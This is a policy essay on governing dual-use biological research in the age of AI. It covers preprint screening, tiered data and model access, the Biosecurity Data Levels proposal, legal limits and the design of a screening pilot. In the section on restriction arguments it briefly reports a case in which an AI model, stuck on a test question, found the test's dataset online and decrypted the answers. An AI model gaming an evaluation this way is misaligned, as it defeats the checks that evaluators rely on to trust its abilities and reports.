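The tick boxes and self-assessments may be good ideas for other reasons. UKRI and CEPI already ask applicants about misuse, and the *Dual-Use Quickscan* could help authors answer. But the study included no grant applications or author declarations, so it can't show whether people would answer accurately. If a server introduced tick boxes, it would gradually collect papers labelled by their authors, who know them best. Some of those labels would be wrong, but researchers could use them to start checking the software.

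Sharma and colleagues also suggest that AI developers leave flagged papers out of the training data for scientific language models. They cite research in which such filtering made models harder to retrain for harmful purposes and preserved their general abilities. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes a similar approach that uses tiered keyword lists to remove or redact risky text before training. False alarms do less harm in this filtering than at a preprint server, because the paper stays public and its author loses nothing. Missed papers remain a problem, and a filtered model can still use a dangerous paper if someone gives it a copy.

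## Weighing openness against restricted access

When a university panel, a funder or a preprint server finds a worrying result, someone has to decide how much of it to make public. Withholding part of it makes the work less useful to other scientists, and helps only if that part matters and stays private.

### The case for openness

COVID-19 vaccines show how open data can speed up the response to an outbreak. In January 2020 a researcher in China published the virus's genome without asking the government for permission, as Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins recounts in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. They could move quickly because scientists had published years of research on SARS, a related virus.

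Pannu points out that clinical trials and distribution took far longer than the design work. But a late start on the design would still have delayed the trials. The SARS research is an even better argument for openness. When it was published, nobody could have known which later outbreak it would help with, so a committee deciding who needed to see it would have had to guess.

Openness also helps scientists find mistakes, although Smith and Sandbrink point out that checking a result doesn't always require full publication. Peer reviewers can examine a file in confidence, and some medical databases let researchers run code on records without seeing them. But only approved people can take part in these arrangements, and they may not include the person who would have spotted the error.

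The fairness argument for open protein models is that a student in Lima can download one on the same day as a professor at Stanford, though she may not have the computer or skills to run it. NTI argues that an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model on someone else's computer, can reach more users than open weights do. Open data don't guarantee a fair share of the benefits either. Many outbreaks begin in lower-income countries, and *Equity in pathogen genomic surveillance* describes how well-resourced institutions use sequences from those countries to develop proprietary tests and treatments and obtain patents. Countries that get little in return may share less, as Indonesia did in 2006.

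Finally, defences against disease depend on shared data and models. The National Academies call high-quality biological data a "strategic national asset" that can help AI detect outbreaks and design countermeasures. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats. A large vaccine laboratory could do much of this work under restricted access because it can easily prove its identity and needs, which a small group with an unusual idea would find harder.

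### The case for limits

The main argument for limits is that nobody can undo a release. Some developers have left viral data out of their models' training, but Pannu told Axios that others can add it back if it is still online. One public dataset can therefore weaken the safeguards of many models, including future ones.

A published file can't be withdrawn, so it makes sense to delay release when the danger is serious and uncertain. But on its own, this argument would justify withholding almost anything. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if people die while a vaccine team waits for data. Anyone who wants a restriction should therefore have a specific reason to think the material is dangerous.

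The other argument is that AI makes scattered information easier to find and combine. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, cites a case reported by Anthropic in which its Claude Opus 4.6 model, stuck on a test question, found the test's dataset online and worked out how to decrypt the answers. This shows that a model can find a file and get past a simple barrier, but not that it can turn many biology papers into something that works in a laboratory. The Boston trial found no clear sign that models enabled novices to do that.

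If AI becomes good at combining information, some restrictions, such as cutting a method from one paper, will stop being useful because a model could reconstruct the method from other papers. Withholding new laboratory measurements would give more protection, because a model can't look up unpublished results.

### Bird flu and botulinum

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. By then Fouchier had described his findings at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

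In February 2012 a WHO meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, about three months after making its recommendation, the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers, which explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and reversed its position. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June. The board reversed its position partly because nobody had a working system for giving the withheld details to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

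The journals and authors could have ignored the advisory board's advice, although few researchers would want to defy the government that funds them. The Dutch government had firmer authority, since it required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. A Dutch court upheld that requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the requirement was lawful. The decision about publication therefore involved an American advisory board, an international health body and Dutch trade law, as well as the two journals.

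In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. Because no known antitoxin seemed to work against it, the team consulted several federal agencies and, with the agreement of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, published the report there without the genetic sequence. The team planned to release the sequence once a treatment existed.

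A genome sequence of the strain was public by the end of 2014. In 2015 other scientists reported that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, so the original reason for secrecy was mistaken. Withholding the sequence was still a reasonable precaution, given what the team knew in 2013, but it made it harder for outsiders to test the claim that no existing antitoxin worked. A group that withholds something because no defence exists should quickly share it with the people best able to check that claim.

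Neither restriction lasted much more than a year. In the botulinum case, that was long enough to be useful because it gave researchers time to work on a specific question. In the bird flu case, the details stayed unpublished only until the advisers changed their minds.

### Sharing part of a result

One middle option is to publish an open summary and keep the methods in a controlled repository. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for this, so that editors don't have to invent them for each paper. The bird flu dispute showed that the repository has to be in place before anyone decides to restrict a paper's methods.

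Another option is to check each person who wants the data. The best-known American example is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), where NIH keeps human genetic data. Researchers give a scientific reason for wanting the data, and a committee of federal employees approves or rejects each request. The procedure is meant to protect patients' privacy, but it could also cover pathogen data.

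Researchers have complained about dbGaP for years. The National Academies report that many scientists disliked having no say in its decisions, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* adds that committees can take months and that some decisions seem arbitrary. NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health data from volunteers, lets researchers start each project without a committee's approval once their institution has signed an agreement and they have taken a course, passed an exam and accepted a code of conduct. They must post a public description of each project and analyse the data on the programme's own system, and they can't take individual records away.

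All of Us also shows a problem with using such systems for AI. Researchers can train a model inside the system but can't take it out, because of concerns about losing control of the data. This restriction would defeat the purpose of a project whose main product is a model for others to use.

Tiered access applies the same idea to models. It matters more for biology models than for chatbots because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains, biology models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request. NTI's framework has four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At the second, users would have to verify their identity and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At the third, they would also need a reason for using the tool, and at the fourth, a specific project that requires it. A developer that offers a tool only through an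 API could apply the checks from one level lower, since it can monitor for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place.

Google DeepMind already gives different users different levels of access to AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. Verifying users before a model answers sensitive biology questions is a less developed practice. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when AI models should refuse such questions, notes that nobody has systematically deployed these checks. It also notes that models hinder legitimate scientists when they refuse harmless questions.

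The last option is to leave some data out of a model's training, as the developers of Evo did. Evo 2, a newer version, did worse on tasks involving the viruses left out of its training. So did ESM3, a protein model trained without viral proteins. Evo 2 improved again after further training on some of the missing data. Leaving data out therefore works best when the model's weights stay private or the missing data are hard to get.

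The National Academies doubt that developers can remove only the training data that would help an attacker. It is hard to tell which data give a model a particular ability, so developers have to remove large blocks, which also makes the model less useful for designing vaccines.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed plan for restricting data is the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) proposal of February 2026, by Doni Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues. A short version appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* gives a longer account. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier, more general call for data controls, made after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. News reports, including the one from Axios, wrongly described them as endorsing the BDL framework,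 which is the work of a much smaller group.

Each level has its own access rule.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users who log in, with records of what they download |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and survival outside the host, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users whose identity someone has verified |
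| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who pass advance screening, under the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in that environment.

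The rules would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, explains that trying to remove information that is already public would probably be futile and could harm research and public health, whereas most of the data needed to train future biology models don't exist yet.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough that two institutions would classify the same dataset alike. Investigators would classify their data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to companies as well as grant holders, and public money would pay for secure computing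 that small laboratories couldn't afford. If Congress were slow to act, NIH could begin with its own grants.

The often-repeated figure that the plan would restrict about 1% of biological data is an estimate from Labenz's introduction to his interview with Pannu. The longer paper gives no percentage. Labenz seems to mean data that link a pathogen's sequence to dangerous properties, which roughly describes levels 2 to 4. Level 1 is much broader, since it may include any new genome sequence from a virus that infects a plant or animal. Most of a plant disease laboratory's new virus data might fall into level 1, even if 99% of biology were unaffected. Logging in is a small burden, but requiring it would end anonymous downloading, and automated tools that collect sequences from many databases would need changes.

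### What pathogen researchers might lose

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic commentary from the University of Virginia, considers whether that exception would work in time. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide whether to open the data before anyone knew that the new virus would cause a pandemic, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had ever met. Much early research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen into level 3 or 4.

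The exception might also be too narrow. COVID vaccine designers relied on research about SARS, which wasn't causing an outbreak in 2020. A better rule would also open data on close relatives of the pathogen causing the outbreak, and it would take effect automatically, for example when a national health agency reports sustained spread. The board could restore some controls later, although it couldn't recall copies people had already made.

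Users of pathogen databases also have reason to worry about gatekeepers. GISAID, the main platform for sharing flu and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept its terms. Critics say it has blocked some users arbitrarily and that outsiders can't see how it makes decisions. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* favours "open, but traceable" access, with stronger guarantees that data will remain available. For level 1, traceable access might provide most of the security benefit without giving anyone the power to deny scientists access.

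Narrow rules can also expand. When NIH drafted a policy on controlled-access data, the American behavioural science federation FABBS (2026) objected that the draft treated all data types identically and applied national security standards to datasets that rarely needed them. That dispute was about privacy, but a pathogen board could make the same mistake if it found one strict rule easier to apply than five.

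Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific basis for the levels is uncertain. They assume that data linking sequences to traits are especially important for dangerous capabilities, yet some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting levels 3 and 4 will achieve less. Some of the proposed security tools also aren't ready. Hidden watermarks in biological data are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

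These objections support a trial at the upper levels more than they support doing nothing. Levels 3 and 4 cover the fewest datasets and those with the greatest potential for harm. A funder could apply these levels to a few new projects, measure how long approvals take, and test whether models trained without the restricted data are less capable.

### A working system for sensitive results

In October 2025, after some negotiation, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of AI protein design and DNA synthesis screening, with some of its data and code under controlled access. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the journal had rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, responded that the vagueness was partly meant to keep bad actors from replicating the work.

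The solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share what they receive.

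The arrangement avoids several problems from the earlier disputes. The system was already in place when the paper came out, and the authors don't decide who gets access. IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently.

Few university groups could afford an endowment, so other papers would need a shared repository with public or philanthropic funding. The system also depends on the committee's judgement and on users keeping their promises. IBBIS could help others decide whether to copy the system by publishing how many people apply, which countries they come from, how long they wait and how many it refuses.

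### Legal limits

The main US policy on open research is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 and later administrations have reaffirmed. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Its rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the government should classify the research. Otherwise it shouldn't restrict federally funded work unless a statute allows it to.

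NSDD-189 makes most of the middle options awkward for a federal agency. A grant term that kept a model's weights private would restrict unclassified research, so the agency would need statutory authority or a voluntary agreement with the researchers. Congress can provide that authority. Smith and Sandbrink cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until the government declassified it. The directive doesn't bind journals, private funders or foreign governments, and a university can still set rules for its own staff.

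Universities should also check export rules before they accept a restriction. Under the main US regulations, results of fundamental research are generally exempt from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A promise to keep a dataset private for security reasons could end that exemption. If the technology is on a control list, the university might then need a licence before sharing it with a foreign student in its own laboratory.

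Free speech protections mainly restrict the government. Under the First Amendment, American courts are very reluctant to let officials block a publication in advance. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later after similar information appeared elsewhere. Public universities are part of government, so an order forbidding a professor to publish could be challenged in court. A private journal or preprint server, however, is free to decline a paper. Appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, but it is less clear how they would treat model weights.

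### Who counts as a legitimate scientist

Anyone who vets users before granting access has to decide whom to trust, and the evidence that is easiest to check, such as a university email address, a list of publications or a large grant, favours people at famous institutions. NTI's interviewees warned that such measures work against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. Smith and Sandbrink make a similar point about judging applicants by their institution's track record. Prestige is also a poor guide to safety. The US government's main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters worked at one of the country's leading biodefence laboratories.

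Access committees can reduce the bias by accepting several kinds of evidence. NTI suggests that a person, not an automated check, should decide on applications, and that a reasonable explanation should count when an applicant lacks the usual credentials. A scientist at a new laboratory in Accra might offer a video call and a letter from the health ministry. Committees should include members from outside rich countries, give reasons for refusals, and compare approval rates across regions, because a pattern is hard to see in individual decisions.

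### Choosing the least restrictive option

A panel, funder or editor can work through six steps:

1. Identify the exact item that causes concern, such as one table or a set of weights, and say who might misuse it and how. If nobody can, publish everything.
2. Find out whether the item is already public or easy to recreate from public sources. If it is, restricting it will mostly inconvenience honest users.
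3. List who would benefit from the item and what form they need it in. Many people who want a model's predictions have no use for its weights.
4. Start from full release and consider stronger options in order: a short delay, an open summary without the sensitive details, an API, checked access to the files, and use only inside a secure environment. Choose the first one that would stop or seriously slow the person described in step 1. Withhold the item completely only if none of them would.
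5. Check that the option is workable. Someone must have the legal authority to impose it, and someone must store the material, review requests and pay for both.
6. Set a date for reviewing the restriction, name someone to hear appeals, and decide in advance what would end it, such as an outbreak or a new treatment.

A group has to decide on training data restrictions earlier, because by step 4 the model already exists. It can apply the first three steps to a dataset before training and leave the dataset out if the model would work nearly as well without it.

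Suppose a veterinary institute in Uruguay has measured how variants of a cattle virus respond to a vaccine. It wants to publish a paper, the measurements and a model trained on them. A review panel worries that someone could use the measurements to help the virus escape the vaccine and damage farming. Nobody else has similar data, so restricting them would make a difference. But farmers and vets need to know which strains the vaccine stops, and vaccine makers need the measurements themselves.

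A delay would achieve little, because no better vaccine is on the way. An open summary would inform vets but wouldn't let them test new strains. The panel therefore publishes the paper with its main findings and offers the model through an API with monitoring for unusual requests. A regional animal health body agrees to hold the measurements and share them with vaccine makers and other researchers who pass a check. If the virus starts to spread widely, vaccine makers anywhere get the measurements immediately. Otherwise the panel reviews the restriction after two years and releases everything if another group has published similar data by then.

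## Evidence to gather before adopting monitoring

The panel in the Uruguayan example already knew which data worried it. A preprint server that monitors every submission has to find such cases among tens of thousands of harmless papers. Before it starts, it should try to find out:

- how many submissions truly warrant a hold, meaning that the paper stays offline while experts review it;
- what share of those papers a screen catches, and how many harmless ones it flags;
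- whether experts who work separately reach the same verdict;
- whether a hold keeps the material from people who might misuse it;
- what monitoring costs in delays, staff time, abandoned research and unequal treatment.

Nobody has good figures on any of these for bioRxiv, but simple arithmetic and journals' records give some idea of what to expect.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 1 preprint in 10,000 warrants a hold, and that a screen catches 90% of those preprints and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the 52,713 preprints that Sharma and colleagues collected, about five would warrant a hold. The screen would catch 4.7 of them on average and flag 527 harmless papers, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

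| Papers that warrant a hold | Share caught | False alarm rate | Papers flagged | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 532 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 532 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 57 | 5 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 574 | 47 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 996 | 474 | 48% |

Catching every worrying paper barely raises the share of flagged papers that are worrying. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises that share as much as if worrying papers were ten times as common. Preprint server staff who are comparing screening programs should therefore check false-alarm rates first.

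A flag can still be a useful reason for a person to read a paper. In the first row, about 1 in 112 flagged papers warrants a hold, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all papers. At 15 minutes per paper, reading the 532 flagged papers would take 133 hours over two years, or a little more than an hour a week. Reading all 52,713 papers would take about 13,200 hours. An automatic two-week hold on every flagged paper would be much harder to justify, because the delays to harmless papers would add up to about 20 years.

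The reader will make mistakes too. Suppose she recognises 90% of the worrying papers among the flags but also wants to hold 5% of the harmless ones. She would then hold about four worrying papers and 26 harmless ones. If a second opinion cut her false alarms to 1%, the server would hold about four worrying papers and five harmless ones. (It might also lose a worrying paper if the second expert disagreed.)

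The number of papers flagged also depends heavily on the filter. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, applied three filters to the same collection of coronavirus papers. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest removed 70.40%. The share of preprints that a program flags is therefore a poor guide to how many are dangerous.

### Papers the filter misses

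Finding out what a screen misses is harder. The keyword filter in the preprint study excluded 50,352 papers. If experts read a random 1,000 of these, and the true share of worrying papers is p, the chance that they find none is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so experts who found none could be fairly confident that the share is no higher than that. But a share of 0.3% would still mean that the filter had missed about 151 worrying papers.

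That result would be nearly useless if only about five preprints in the whole collection warranted a hold. If the filter had missed all five, experts would need to read about 22,700 papers, or 45% of those excluded, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes each, that is nearly three years of full-time work.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model, not experts, score 500 of the excluded papers. The scores were very low, which is mildly reassuring. But even if experts had read the same 500 and found none of them worrying, about 300 worrying papers could remain among the rest.

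It would be more efficient to look where mistakes are likely, such as among papers that release a design model but name no dangerous agent. If 300 of the excluded papers released new biology models, an expert could read all their abstracts in about two weeks, which would show how the filter performs on the papers that AI makes most relevant. The server's staff could also run known worrying papers through the filter and count how many get through.

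### What journals have found

Journals have screened papers for misuse for more than 20 years, and a few have published their numbers. Rappert (2014) collected several in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the main journals in the field, sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. At those rates, screening would flag between 10 and 20 of the 52,713 preprints.

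Funders found few cases as well. Between 2009 and early 2014, Wellcome flagged only two applications for possible misuse, and it turned both down on scientific merit.

ASM's system for screening manuscripts resembles what some people now want from preprint servers. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that software searches each manuscript for worrying words and listed agents, and people separately assess it using a set of questions. The editor-in-chief reviews anything flagged and can pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the government's biosecurity advisory board. As of February 2023, ASM had never rejected a manuscript or cut material from one over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial. Journals usually respond to papers that raise dual-use concerns by asking for more detail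 about safety precautions, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*.

The Nature group's editors found no papers that deserved refusal among 74,000. If their standard was right, this suggests that fewer than about 1 in 25,000 papers deserve refusal, or at most two in the preprint collection. A hold is a milder step than refusal, so more papers might warrant one, but a hold rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't look like an underestimate.

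The other explanation is that editors don't recognise dangerous papers. Harris (2016), a security researcher advising a National Academies committee, cited a survey in which only 11 of 127 journal editors had any experience of biosecurity review. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a separate survey of 155 life science journals, of which 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

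Some worrying work may never reach a journal. Rappert cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six scientists had changed their research, or how they shared it, because of concerns about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower. Rappert also points out that most papers add only a little to earlier work, so it is hard to say that any one of them creates the danger.

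These records also date from before AI biology tools were common, so a server needs its own figures on how often editors see a problem.

### Whether holds work, and what they cost

Very few cases show what happens after a journal refuses a paper. Nightingale's *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* describes an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two manuscripts over security concerns, one on smallpox and one on anthrax. The smallpox paper was published elsewhere after its author refused to make the changes she wanted. In 2016 Harris knew of no other such rejections in more than a decade. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often refusal fails, but the smallpox case shows that a paper can still be published after a journal rejects it over security concerns.

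A preprint server could collect better evidence at little cost by having a staff member search other servers, journals and code repositories for the same material six months after each hold or refusal. If most of it had appeared unchanged, the holds and refusals would only have delayed its release.

*The NIH and Preprints* (telescoper, 2026) reports that NIH intends to issue a draft policy under which all the researchers it supports would post their results on an eligible preprint server. The eligible servers are bioRxiv, medRxiv, Research Square and arXiv, so an author could comply by moving a held paper to another server, as with HHMI's rule. The policy would probably also bring in many more papers. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reported in October that its servers had not yet had the deluge seen elsewhere, although AI-assisted submissions were increasing.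 It would be sensible to measure normal screening times now, before the volume changes.

Delays and staff hours are easy to record. To detect unequal treatment, the server could compare how often it holds papers on similar subjects from different countries and institutions. It could also give the same papers to two panels and compare their decisions. Harris warned that voluntary guidance would lead journals to treat similar research differently, and two panels at one server could do the same.

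Deterred research is the hardest harm to measure, because a scientist who drops a project leaves no submission to count. A preprint server could survey authors about whether screening has changed what they study or post, and track whether papers on closely screened subjects decline relative to papers on other subjects. Neither method would prove that screening caused the change.

### Designing a pilot

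According to the Congressional Research Service, the new DNA synthesis policy directs NIST to develop protocols for testing how suppliers screen orders. This is a useful precedent for preprint screening, but no one has an equivalent there, so a preprint server would have to build its own test.

The server first needs a set of papers that experts have judged. Three specialists should read each paper and say whether they would post it, ask for changes or hold it, before they see one another's answers. The server should keep their disagreements in the results. At least one specialist should understand AI models, and the group should come from more than one region. Rappert cites research in which scientists in sub-Saharan Africa regarded dual-use risks as hypothetical and associated biosecurity more with poor waste disposal.

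Few worrying papers will be available for testing the software. The Nature group's 28, ASM's three and the six manuscripts the US government had sent to its advisory board by 2016 total at most 37, and some may be duplicates. If the server found 40 and its software caught 36, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. A language model's training data probably covers the disputes over the most famous papers, so the model may recognise those papers without assessing their content. The server should report results for obscure papers separately. It also needs at least 1,000 harmless papers, including many ordinary studies of dangerous diseases, to estimate the false alarm rate.

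Next, the software should run on new submissions for six months without affecting what the server posts. bioRxiv would receive about 13,000 papers in that time, and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 130 flags, enough for a good estimate of the workload. The trial would not measure the catch rate well, because if 1 in 10,000 papers is worrying, there is about a 27% chance that none would arrive in those six months. One senior person should see the highest-scoring papers as they come in, because it would be irresponsible to ignore an obvious danger for the sake of a clean experiment.

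The third step is a blind comparison. Experts would read the 130 flagged papers mixed with 130 others, without knowing which were flagged, because knowing might lead them to look for reasons to agree with the software. The server should then check what its volunteer screeners decided about the same papers. If the screeners had already noticed every paper that worried the experts, the software would add nothing, even if it was accurate.

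If the software does improve screening, the server could use it for a year, with a flag only sending the paper to a human reader. Two experts would have to approve any hold, which would end after two weeks, and the author could appeal. Harris noted that everyone who reviews dual-use research under US policy has some interest in seeing it published, so at least one of the experts should work outside the author's field.

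The server should publish the results even if they are disappointing. They should include the number of flags, holds and successful appeals; the length of delays; how often experts disagreed; and how many held papers appeared elsewhere.

Finally, the pilot needs a stopping rule, written before the silent run so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results. For example, the pilot could end after the year unless the server's board votes to renew it, and end early if the typical flagged paper waits more than five days or if, after at least eight appeals, authors have won more than a quarter of them. The rule should also cover a year with no correct flags. Under the original assumptions, the software would correctly flag about 2.4 of a year's 26,000 submissions, and the chance of none is about 9%. Such a year would therefore suggest that worrying papers are rarer than assumed, or that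 the software misses them.

### Why the list should stay private

A public list of flagged papers would save an attacker the work of searching, even though anyone can already read the papers. It would reduce tens of thousands of preprints to a few hundred, and if it included scores, it would rank those by how worrying they looked.

The argument for publishing *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is that people who design safeguards need the evidence. That argument is much weaker for publishing a list of the papers a screen flags. Policymakers need to know how many papers were flagged and how accurate the screen is, and they can learn both without seeing the titles.

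A public list of suspicious research would also be unfair to authors. If 99% of the flags were wrong, it would include hundreds of scientists by mistake, and their funders or employers might not read the caveats.

The annotated dataset that Sharma and colleagues plan to release would help others check their study, but it raises the same problems. They could keep most of the benefit by publishing the method and overall results, and sharing individual scores only with researchers who agree to keep them private. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Global Risk Index doesn't name the finalist AI tools it assessed. This caution also makes the index harder for outsiders to build on.

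### Precaution or proof

People who favour precaution argue that a pilot could take two years, and that nobody can withdraw what becomes public in the meantime. People who want proof first reply that restrictions have definite drawbacks, while the danger is mostly hypothetical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* takes roughly the second view. It recommends more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and properly controlled tests, before governments require assessments that may not measure anything useful. In 2025, the National Academies found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI biology tools.

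Rappert's history shows how much policy depends on who has to prove their case. After the attacks of 2001, the US government took sweeping measures against terrorism on the basis of unlikely but catastrophic threats. But in the life sciences, people who wanted restrictions had to demonstrate the risk, while most participants assumed that research was beneficial.

Part of the disagreement is about numbers. Every hold has a cost, but it brings a benefit only if the paper is truly worrying and the hold keeps it from someone who would misuse it. Holds are worthwhile on average if:

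benefit of a successful hold ÷ cost of a hold > 1 ÷ (share of holds that are correct × share of correct holds that work)

If 0.9% of holds are correct and half of those work, the benefit of a hold that works has to be more than about 220 times the cost of each hold for holds to be worthwhile. If expert review raises the share of correct holds to 45%, the benefit has to be only about four times the cost.

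Preventing a pandemic is worth far more than avoiding 220 short delays, but holding one paper only makes a pandemic slightly less likely. If a successful hold reduced the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by one in ten million, it would save a tenth of a life on average. Delays to 220 papers, some of them about treatments, could do more harm than that. If it reduced the chance by one in ten thousand, it would save 100 lives on average, and the hold would be easy to justify. No one knows which figure is closer, and a pilot wouldn't reveal it. But a pilot can greatly reduce the harm from delays by reducing the number of mistaken holds.

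### "If-then" rules

An "if-then" rule, which ties a response agreed in advance to a measured capability, is a compromise between acting now and waiting.

In the National Academies version, monitoring starts with data, because developers can't train a capable model without them. If a certain dataset appears, the government watches for the capability it might make possible. If a model acquires that capability, officials watch for a dangerous output. Crossing a threshold leads to a risk assessment and, where necessary, measures to reduce the risk. The committee wanted the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to run the system, and suggested testing tools in a closed computing environment.

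One of the committee's examples is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself. If such a model appeared, officials would assess the risk of weapons development. AI-designed bacteriophages may already meet this condition, depending on what "predictably" means and whether viruses that infect only bacteria count. A usable rule has to settle both questions in advance and name who decides when the condition is met.

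RAND's framework of December 2026 is more closely tied to policy. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) identifies hazardous capabilities that biology tools might acquire, sets a risk threshold for each and matches it with policy responses. Some of the responses are preparations that governments can make before a tool reaches the threshold, which partly answers the objection that an if-then rule comes too late for the model that triggers it. The RAND report finds that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools.

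The idea has support among specialists. Participants in workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured linking concrete triggers to agreed responses. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also calls for clear triggers before a crisis. This support is not evidence that the thresholds would be set in the right place. Tests of AI models are still far from measuring real-world risk, as Turner's review of benchmarks argues, so thresholds based on them could flag tools that aren't dangerous and miss some that are.

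A preprint server could apply the idea without running any tests. It might adopt a rule that once an independent body, such as RAND's planned observatory, finds that a type of tool has crossed a threshold, an expert will read any paper releasing a new tool of that type before the server posts it. The server could agree on the experts and the time limit for their review now. It would have no extra work until such a finding, and afterwards it would need to check perhaps a few papers a month.

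### How much proof each change needs

Other changes need less evidence than a hold because they do less harm if they turn out to be useless.

| Change | Main cost if it doesn't work | Evidence to seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Author declaration or grant self-assessment | A few minutes per author | Authors understand the question and usually answer it as an expert would |
| Software flag that only prompts a reader | Staff time | Flagged papers worry experts more often than unflagged ones |
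| University review of a few projects | Staff time and some delay | Two reviewers usually reach the same decision |
| Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen | Extra checks for suppliers and buyers | Screening catches dangerous orders in independent tests |
| Short hold on a preprint | Delays, mostly to harmless papers | Few false alarms, agreement among experts, and signs that held material stays private |
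| Restricted access to data | Lost research and unequal access | Models trained without the data are clearly less capable, and the data are hard to get elsewhere |

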